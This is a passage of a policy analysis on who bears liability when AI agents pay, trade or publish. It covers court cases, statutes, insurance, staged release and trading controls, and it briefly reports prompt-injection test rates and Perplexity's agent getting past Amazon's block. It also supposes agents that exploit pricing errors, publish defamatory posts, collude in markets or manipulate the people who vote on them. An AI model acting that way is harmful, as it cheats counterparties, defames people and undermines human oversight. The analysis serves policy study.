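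A New York enforcement attorney at the November conference proposed a simpler rule, that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider can improve the agent and spread the cost of refunds across all its users. In the holiday example, full refunds would add about $4 to the cost of each trip if the provider did nothing to prevent the mistakes. The provider would need a way to reject false claims, so this proposal depends on reliable mandates too. It works badly for a self-hosted agent running on a downloaded model, because the company that released the model may have no control over the agent and no contract covering its payments.

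Liability could also be shared with the agent's provider. The UK splits the cost of reimbursement equally between the sending and receiving banks, which gives both a reason to stop fraud. Including the provider in a similar split might make it easier to extend reimbursement to payments made by deceived agents, since banks would no longer pay the full cost of weaknesses in software they did not choose. A fixed split is cheap to administer, but careful providers would pay the same share as careless ones.

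Wagman's remaining proposal is a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, similar to the duties of brokers and financial advisers. OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that later earned fees from merchants could be tempted to steer users towards them. The duty would require disclosure of such payments and independent checks on whose interests the agent served. It would address biased choices within the spending limit, which payment law mostly ignores. However, a single biased purchase would be hard to tell from an honest mistake.

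Wagman doubts that the companies writing payment protocols will settle these questions themselves. They all benefit from a common format for identity and payment data, but each would prefer someone else to bear the losses.

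## Courts, statutes and proposals on liability

If the companies behind payment protocols won't settle who is liable for an agent's actions, the question goes to the courts, which have decided very little so far. The best-known ruling on AI agents concerns a computer hacking law. Two older cases, about a chatbot and an ordinary trading program, offer some guidance on other questions of liability.

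### Who "accesses" Amazon?

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from the user's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon objected before Comet came out, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. In August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity got past the barrier within 24 hours with a software update.

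Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the AI agent's access to its website, even if its customers had. The appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, according to the law firm alert *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?* by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

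On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. Their reasoning depends on how the software works. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers.

In the Act, "access" means entering a computer system. The Act applies to "whoever" does so, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reading, the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

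Amazon had relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to be sent through Facebook's site. The judges found that case different because Perplexity had no direct contact with Amazon's computers. Because the Act creates crimes as well as civil claims, they also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for letting an agent help them shop.

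Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. It included the possibility that the Assistant would miss the best price or product, which Cooley says the court found weak and abstract. Shoppers bear that kind of harm, a little at a time, and Amazon was poorly placed to prove it.

### What the ruling means for users and providers

The ruling is only a forecast of who would win on the evidence so far, and it doesn't make users responsible for everything their agents do. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they also didn't decide whether the access was authorised, or whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be the one gaining access.

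The result could easily differ for an agent whose browser runs in the provider's data centre, because the provider's computers would contact Amazon directly. This distinction makes some sense in a law against breaking into computers, but it would be a poor way to decide who pays for a wrong purchase, since where the browser runs has little to do with who could have prevented the mistake.

The ruling may have helped users less than Perplexity, because the judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a software supplier even though, as he understands the facts, ticket brokers operated the software. A provider can therefore lose under other laws even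 when its customers operate the software.

Contract claims can be serious too. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn and won an important appeal under the anti-hacking law. hiQ later lost a claim under LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

Amazon asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The court had based its original ruling on an agreed description of the software, so the ruling could be undermined if that description was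 false. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Meta's new agent, Muse, and told its users that an unauthorised agent broke the terms they had accepted.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt applied after flying and did not receive the discount.

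In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The member found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

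The British Columbia small-claims decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only answered questions. The tribunal applied negligence law, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have had a defence. Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked.

Moffatt was in an unusually good position to claim. The airline was easy to find and able to pay, Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, and the tribunal's fees were C$125. Even so, the decision came 15 months after the flight.

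### Whose knowledge counts when a program trades by mistake

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which supplied most of the orders on the exchange. With few orders left, the exchange's software wrongly classified two customers' loans as at risk and bought ether for them at the best price available. The only available offers to sell came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04.

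In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the exchange's contract did not allow it to cancel the trades. Under its terms, a filled order was "irreversible". An exchange that wants to undo absurd trades therefore needs a clear rule in place beforehand.

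Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No person at either firm knew of the trades when they happened, so the judges asked whether the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm when other orders disappeared, and that he had thought a sale at that price unlikely.

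The programmer's knowledge counted from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. Deliberately ignoring the obvious would also have counted as knowledge. Lord Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices.

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, and nobody writes down its prices in advance. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* discusses whose state of mind should count instead.

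The operator who wrote the agent's instructions is the obvious person whose knowledge to examine, but may never have thought about mistaken prices. Suppose the agent's log reads "this price looks like an error, so buy as many as possible". Under the Singapore test, the operator would have actual knowledge if they read that line before the trade, and perhaps if they deliberately avoided the log. It is unclear how the test applies if they simply didn't look, even though the log is very strong evidence of an attempt to exploit a mistake.

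### Contracts made without a person

US law settled long ago that a program can make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

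That condition leaves open whether a particular order counts as the customer's. If a customer's shopping agent orders a $450 bicycle against a $300 limit, the customer can't escape the sale on the grounds that no human approved it. The customer has to argue that the order was not theirs, and a signed mandate with the $300 limit would support that argument.

The Uniform Act also lets a buyer who makes an error in a shop's automated system, such as typing 10 instead of 1, cancel the order if the system gave no chance to correct the error and the buyer acts promptly. This rule doesn't cover errors made by the buyer's own agent, so a customer whose agent orders ten items instead of one must rely on the general law of mistake or the shop's returns policy.

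### California's rule against blaming the AI

AB 316, codified in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

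AB 316 removes one defence, "the agent did it", but doesn't make anyone liable. The victim must still prove every part of the claim, and defendants may still present evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. For example, an operator can argue that the agent had never done anything similar and that the provider's model was defective, and the provider can reply that the operator gave the agent reckless instructions. AB 316 therefore does little to settle who is responsible when several parties contribute to a harm (the "many-hands problem").

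### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The victim must show the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

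The Directive handles delayed harm fairly well. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, usually within an outer limit of ten years.

Its main weakness for agents that pay and trade is that it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and property or data used for professional purposes is largely excluded. The preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

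The Directive may allow a claim if an agent deletes a family's photographs, but it doesn't cover purely economic losses, such as money the agent sends to a fake shop, loses in a bad trade or overpays across many small purchases. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude the developers of some self-hosted agents from liability under it. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI.

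### A defamatory post that nobody read

Suppose a self-hosted agent publishes a post falsely stating that a named volunteer took bribes to reject code. The operator had told it to blog often and never saw the post. (The matplotlib attack raises a similar problem, although much of it was opinion, which is harder to sue over.)

California's AB 316 prevents the operator from arguing that the agent wrote the post autonomously, but US defamation law still requires fault. A private person must show at least negligence, and a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the post had no belief about whether it was true. As in Singapore, the more completely an operator ignores the agent, the harder it becomes to prove a guilty state of mind.

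A court could avoid this by looking at the earlier decision to let the agent publish posts that nobody had read. Giving the agent a blog, a combative personality and no rule about naming people might be negligent, but it is much less certain that this could amount to reckless disregard for the truth.

The volunteer might instead sue a richer defendant, such as the site that hosts the blog or the company whose model wrote the post. The site is probably safe, because a federal law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what others post. It is doubtful that the law also protects the model's company, but the company has other defences. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host faced an embezzlement claim. The journalist had not believed it, and the court found neither negligence nor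 damage. A claim over a published post that readers believed would be stronger.

The EU Directive would help the victim only if the post caused a recognised psychological injury and the victim could show that the software was defective. It doesn't cover damage to reputation.

### Duties for the operator

The smallest change would be to give operators a clear duty to supervise their agents by taking reasonable precautions, such as reading posts that name people or checking an agent's total spending each month. US courts often judge care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent.

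Suppose one post in 10,000 defames somebody, with an average loss of $50,000. The expected harm is $5 per post. Paying a person $30 an hour to spend two minutes reading each post costs $1 per post, so an operator who publishes unread posts is careless. At one defamatory post in 100,000, the expected harm is only 50 cents, and reading every post would cost more than it saves. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The victim would also need to find out what the operator did on a private computer.

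Vicarious liability would avoid some of this. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer supervised them. But the employee must have committed a wrong, and a program can't be negligent in the ordinary legal sense. Courts would have to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful for a person. That test seems workable for a false accusation, but less so for a trade made faster than a human could have considered it.

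Strict liability holds operators responsible regardless of fault, which gives them a reason to run fewer risky agents as well as to supervise them better. But the law would need to specify which harms count. An agent that buys from one restaurant takes business from another, and few people would hold the operator liable for that loss. Operators are also often the party with the least ability to correct the model and the least money, so strict liability for them could produce many judgments that no one can collect.

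### Liability for the provider

Providers can prevent a repeated mistake for every operator at once. If a model tends to pay dishonest sellers twice, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, one change to the model or its wallet software could stop it. Providers are also easier to find than operators, and the large ones can pay damages.

Holding model developers liable is difficult because they often can't see or control what happens after release. The operator in the matplotlib case set the agent's instructions and switched between several companies' models. Making any one of those companies pay in full would punish it for someone else's choices. The company might then forbid mostly harmless uses, and operators might switch to downloaded models.

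A provider could instead be liable for defects in its product, and the operator for how the agent was set up. That division is fair in principle, but it would encourage the two to argue over who was to blame, which AB 316 still permits, and the victim would have to pay lawyers during the dispute.

### Insurance, bonds and agents as legal persons

Compulsory insurance, which drivers already need in most places, would help victims when an operator can't pay, but not when they can't trace the operator. In the earlier example of the overcharging shop, the insurer would expect to pay only $60,000, so it would have no more reason than the operator to want the $100,000 checking system. A multiplied award would change this, but California and New York don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so the multiplier would need some other legal basis.

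With a posted bond, the operator deposits money before the agent starts work, and victims claim against the deposit. If the deposit is tied to the agent's wallet or account, victims can be paid without identifying an anonymous operator. Someone still has to judge the claims. A bond large enough to repay the shop's buyers would also tie up $600,000. At 5% interest, that would cost $30,000 a year, which a large company could afford but most individuals could not.

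Legal personality would let an agent own money, make contracts and be sued. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The idea has some appeal when no human is closely connected to a decision, but it would also let operators put a risky activity in a separate legal person with almost no money. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person, Moffatt might have won against a defendant that couldn't pay. Companies can already create this problem through thinly funded subsidiaries, but courts sometimes hold the owner liable, and any law on electronic persons would need to let them do the same.

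### What insurers have been doing

Insurers have started to exclude AI risks and also to sell cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. One of them removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes defamation. A business with this exclusion might not be covered if its AI agent publishes a defamatory post that nobody read first.

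In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's exclusion would apply to claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an error by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers rely on pooling losses that are mostly independent, and correlated mistakes undermine pooling just as they undermine averaging across trading agents.

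Other firms now insure AI systems. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering liability cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The cover pays when a system performs worse than initially expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It might not pay for losses from an agent that had always been wrong 5% of the time, even if those errors were expensive. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard, which could make premiums depend on the precautions taken.

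Neither these exclusions nor the banks' new terms show how much agents have cost anyone, since an insurer may exclude a risk because it lacks the data to set a price.

### Two test cases

The proposals look different when applied to particular harms. In the table, the delayed harm is the false post about bribes, which the volunteer discovers two years later, after losing a job offer. The diffuse harm is the shop overcharging 200,000 buyers by $3 each.

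| Proposal | False post discovered after two years | $3 overcharge to 200,000 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to supervise | Depends on whether the operator kept records | Skipping the $100,000 check was careless, but hardly anyone will sue over $3 |
| Vicarious or strict liability of the operator | Removes the dispute over supervision, but the operator may have disappeared | Easier to prove, though the operator still expects to pay only $60,000 |
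| Provider liability | Gives the victim a solvent defendant, if records show which model wrote the post | Works well if the model caused the error, and poorly if the shop set the wrong fee |
| Compulsory insurance | Fails if the policy covers only claims made while it is in force | Money is available, but only if someone brings the claims |
| Posted bond | Fails if the operator has already withdrawn the deposit | Could repay everyone automatically if payment records identify the buyers |
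| Legal personality | The agent may have been shut down and its wallet emptied | Pays no more than the agent owns |

The choice of liability rule may not matter for the volunteer, because the time to sue may run out first. California allows one year to sue for defamation, and for a public web page the year normally starts at publication, even if the victim hasn't seen the page. England also has a one-year limit, but judges can extend it. Starting the year at discovery would help people who find harmful text late, but it would leave every newspaper and blogger exposed to old claims for much longer. A narrower exception for text that no person reviewed before publication would avoid most of that exposure and give operators a reason to read what their agents post.

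The buyers mainly need someone to bring a claim on behalf of all of them. A class action can do this unless the shop's terms require individual arbitration. A regulator such as the FTC can act even if they do, though the card scheme had run for about four years before the FTC went to court.

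## Limiting what agents may do: staged release, spending caps and trading controls

Lawsuits and regulatory cases come after a loss, but an operator or provider can also limit the loss beforehand by giving an agent limited powers at first and expanding them only as evidence of its performance builds up. Ordinary software firms release new versions to a few users first. With an agent, the operator or provider can gradually expand both the number of users and what the agent is allowed to do.

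| What widens | Early stage | Later stage | What is left after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 volunteers | All paying customers | Tasks already under way |
| Tools | Reading web pages | Paying, posting, signing contracts | Posts and contracts already made |
| Sums | $50 per order | $1,000 per order | Settled payments |
| Counterparties | Five known suppliers | Any seller | Card details that new sellers have stored |
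| Unsupervised time | One action | One week | Mistakes nobody has found yet |

Multiplying these limits together gives the most that agents can misspend between checks. If 1,000 users each have an agent that makes ten purchases a day of up to $50, and someone checks the results every day, that maximum is $500,000. Doubling the number of users, the purchase cap and the time between checks raises it to $4 million. Relaxing one limit at a time also makes it easier to trace a new problem to its cause, which Anthropic couldn't do in Project Vend because it kept changing several things at once.

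Whoever runs the release should write down in advance which results would allow the next stage and which would halt the current one. The decision usually belongs to the provider, which earns more from a wider release, or to the operator, who saves time by checking less, so both have a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

### Limited previews and required confirmations

Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in stages. In August 2025, it gave the agent to 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive plan. Anthropic reported that in 123 prompt-injection tests, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. It blocked the agent from financial websites, among others, and made it ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. In November, after reporting that attacks on a newer model succeeded about 1% of the time, Anthropic opened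 the agent to everyone on that plan, and in December to all paying customers.

In this case, the evidence came before the wider release. But Anthropic had not said publicly how low the rate had to be, and a test of deliberate attacks can't detect mistakes an agent makes when nobody is attacking it.

OpenAI first released its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025 to US subscribers who paid $200 a month. Its system card, the safety document published with the product, describes a trial of 100 ordinary tasks without safeguards. The agent made 13 harmful errors, five of them irreversible or potentially serious, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before important actions, and the model did so in 92% of the cases where it should have. The later ChatGPT Wallet requires a person to approve every purchase.

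Payment networks can also limit access to customers of particular banks. Mastercard's Agent Pay began in Australia in January 2026 with one bank's debit cards and another's credit cards, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

Confirmation requests lose their value if people approve them by habit. If an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 1,000 is wrong, the user will see a bad request about once a month, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. In a study of its coding agent that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work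 as a whole. That is a sensible way to supervise code, which is usually easy to change back, but it suits payments less well.

A routine confirmation can leave the user worse off, because an approved purchase is harder to dispute. If agents asked for confirmation only for large orders and new sellers, users would get fewer requests and be more likely to read them.

### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

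Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, a firm should restrict an agent's tools and access before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, and release it gradually. The firm might start with trained users, well-tested tools or less sensitive systems. A person should approve high-stakes actions and those that are hard to reverse, such as payments. The framework also covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. It gives no figures for spending caps or the length of a stage, so two firms could follow it and take very different risks.

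Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote for organisations whose agents deal with other people's agents. An organisation can restrict its own agents as it likes, and a shared marketplace can impose common rules on its members. Nobody can impose such rules on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty there as a possible attacker.

They describe two ways to operate there, which lead to opposite designs. In the first, the organisation gives the agent a narrow goal, few tools and fixed procedures, and testers try both to attack it from outside and to break out of its restrictions from within. Such an agent, like a customer service agent that can only help people choose from a catalogue, can do little damage, but it also can't do most of what makes a general-purpose agent useful.

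In the second setting, the agent keeps broad powers and relies on voluntary infrastructure, such as identity services and reputation systems, to decide whom to trust. Reid and colleagues consider most of this infrastructure immature. They therefore add limits that the organisation can enforce alone, including a maximum exposure to each counterparty and "circuit breakers" that cap an agent's rate of actions and total resource use. They admit that the thresholds are hard to choose.

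Their advice about counterparties exposes a weakness in staged release. A seller's good behaviour is poor evidence of honesty because a dishonest seller can fake it, so a clean record at a $50 limit is better evidence about the agent than about the people it deals with. A dishonest seller could deliver 50 small orders perfectly, wait for the buyer's agent to receive a higher limit, and then cheat on a large order.

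One of the paper's examples shows how a reversal can fail. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again immediately before each commitment would prevent this. The paper also suggests a clearance period, a delay between agreement and completion in which a person can step in. An x402 payment settles in about a second, so the operator would have to build this delay into the wallet.

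### A purchase agent in three stages

A hypothetical firm releases an agent to buy office supplies and moves it to the next release stage after 30 days if there have been no wrong payments or complaints.

| | Stage 1 (days 1–30) | Stage 2 (days 31–60) | Stage 3 (from day 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 5 approved | 50 approved | Any |
| Cap per order | $50 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Cap per month | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
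| Human approval | Every order | Orders above $100 | First order from a new seller |
| Orders per month | 20 | 100 | 500 |

The first problem is that 20 correct orders are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If each order has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* orders are right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *n* = 20, this is still 5% when *e* is about 14%, so a first stage without errors can't confidently rule out an error rate just below 14%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 orders without an error, or 15 months at the pace of stage 1. The firm also needs to count orders that a person corrected or refused as errors, since the agent would have placed them on its own in a later stage.

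Suppose that in one order out of ten, the agent accepts a small discount in return for a 12-month service contract at $40 a month, with the first payment due after 90 days. The contract costs nothing on the day of the order, so it passes every cap, and the person approving orders in stage 1 sees a discount.

When the first bill arrives on day 91, the agent has been in stage 3 for a month and has placed 620 orders. Of these, 62 came with a contract, and those contracts will cost the firm $29,760 in total. The agent accepted only two of them in stage 1. If the firm had kept the agent in stage 1 until the first bill came, the agent would have placed 60 orders and accepted six contracts, at a cost of $2,880.

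A release stage can reveal a delayed harm only if it lasts longer than the delay. If a harm takes 90 days to appear, a 30-day stage will end too soon to reveal it. A 120-day stage would reveal harm from actions taken in the first 30 days, but two such stages would take eight months, compared with two months for two 30-day stages. Card disputes cause the same difficulty because customers can file them months after a purchase.

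If the firm can guess what kind of harm to expect, it can take easier precautions than waiting. A $50 cap on total commitments, including future payments, would have blocked the first $480 contract. Someone could also read a sample of the sellers' terms on day 30. Neither precaution helps with harms that nobody thought of, and for those the firm must either wait or accept the risk.

### Letting affected people fund or halt an agent

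In the example, the firm judges its own agent. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose letting the people the agent affects decide instead. In each period of their model, people who want the agent to run contribute units of a special governance currency in its favour, and people who want it stopped contribute against it. The result determines how much computing power the agent receives. A signed licence on the chip enforces the decision, so an agent that loses the vote stops running.

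Contributions don't simply add up. For contributions *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the support on each side is

*S* = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)².

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The objector contributes more than the supporters' combined 20, but the supporters' contributions count as (5 × √4)² = 100 and the objector's as 36, so the net support is 64.

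An agent needs more net support to start than to continue. If the margins were 50 to start and 20 to continue (invented figures), this agent could start with its net support of 64. If a second objector then contributed 9 units, the opposition would rise from 36 to (6 + 3)² = 81. Net support would fall to 19, and the agent would have to stop until it returned to 50. Agents also need a minimum level of support, and no amount of support can raise the safety ceiling on computing power.

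This rule is promising for diffuse harm, because many small objections count for much more than one large one. But Chandra and colleagues go too far in saying that it filters out wealth. If the single objector had contributed 144 units instead of 36, they would have outweighed all five supporters. The rule also depends on each participant being a real, distinct person. Someone who splits 100 units among ten false identities raises their support from 100 to 1,000.

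The proposal is a theoretical model, suited only to agents with a known community of affected people, reversible effects, and harm that grows with computing power. Many agents that pay fail the last condition, since transferring $10,000 takes hardly more computation than transferring $10. When overcharging is spread across many buyers, those who haven't noticed it also can't object. The paper's main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. The paper suggests that a regulator could require the scheme for some high-impact agents, and that cooperatives might adopt it voluntarily. To attract companies, the scheme would cap the liability of those that stay within the authorised limits, which would leave victims to bear more of any loss the voters failed to foresee.

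### What trading firms learned in 2010 and 2012

Limits on automated decisions have a much longer history in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' joint report, the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

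The main US share indices fell by around 9% during the day, much of it within minutes, and some shares briefly traded at one cent. The fall in the futures ended when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. How much of the crash the program caused is still disputed, and in 2016 a London trader pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market that day.

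In 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, staged the release of its code for a new stock exchange programme, installing it on a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained an old, unused function. When the exchange programme opened on 1 August, a reused setting switched that function on. The function could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

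The staging didn't help because each stage only added servers. The fault couldn't appear until live orders arrived, and they reached all eight servers on the same morning. Knight's other safeguards also failed. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's systems sent automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but staff did not treat them as warnings. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function there too. A firm that plans to reverse a stage should therefore test the reversal as well as the release.

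### Trading controls and whom they bind

Market rules contain three main kinds of control. A pre-trade limit rejects an order that is too large, too far from the market price or beyond what the trader can afford. A kill switch cancels a trader's outstanding orders and stops new ones. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to run pre-trade checks, under their own control, on every order they send to an exchange, whether it comes from a person or a program. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under this rule. Exchanges also halt all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

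EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Firms must also release each new algorithm under preset limits on the number of assets it may trade, the size and number of its orders, the positions it may hold and the exchanges it may use. This legal duty to stage releases already applies to investment firms that trade through a language model.

It generally doesn't apply to a private individual with an agent and a brokerage account. The broker's checks still cover that person's orders, but they mostly test whether an order is safe for the account and the broker. If a thousand customers' agents each sold 300 shares in the same four minutes, every order would pass. US derivatives regulation also emphasises intermediaries. In 2020, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission dropped a plan to regulate algorithmic traders directly and adopted risk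 principles for exchanges instead. On a decentralised exchange there may be no broker, and the program that executes the trade runs only the checks its developers wrote into it.

Circuit breakers can also backfire. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell first. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that day. Trading agents that know the threshold might rush to sell even faster. A circuit breaker can also fail to start, as the US-style pause did after the false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulations.

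### The Bank of England's warnings

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. In its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the committee said AI-based strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. But Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI yet and was monitoring its use (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

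Parliament's Treasury Committee called this a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank of England disagreed in a letter published in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was already running simulations, including tests for herding.

By the summer the Bank's view had changed. In a speech titled *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents which react alike to the same triggers could make a market fall worse (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading for everyone if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also raised the idea of building public policy goals into the objectives of trading agents, and said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human approve every action. Reuters described the speech as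 a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026).

In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch without waiting for regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). When Hall returned to the subject in November, he now thought autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

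The committee's latest assessment, published two weeks later in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), cites recent incidents that show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee wants safeguards to increase with agents' authority, in effect a staged release for the financial system.

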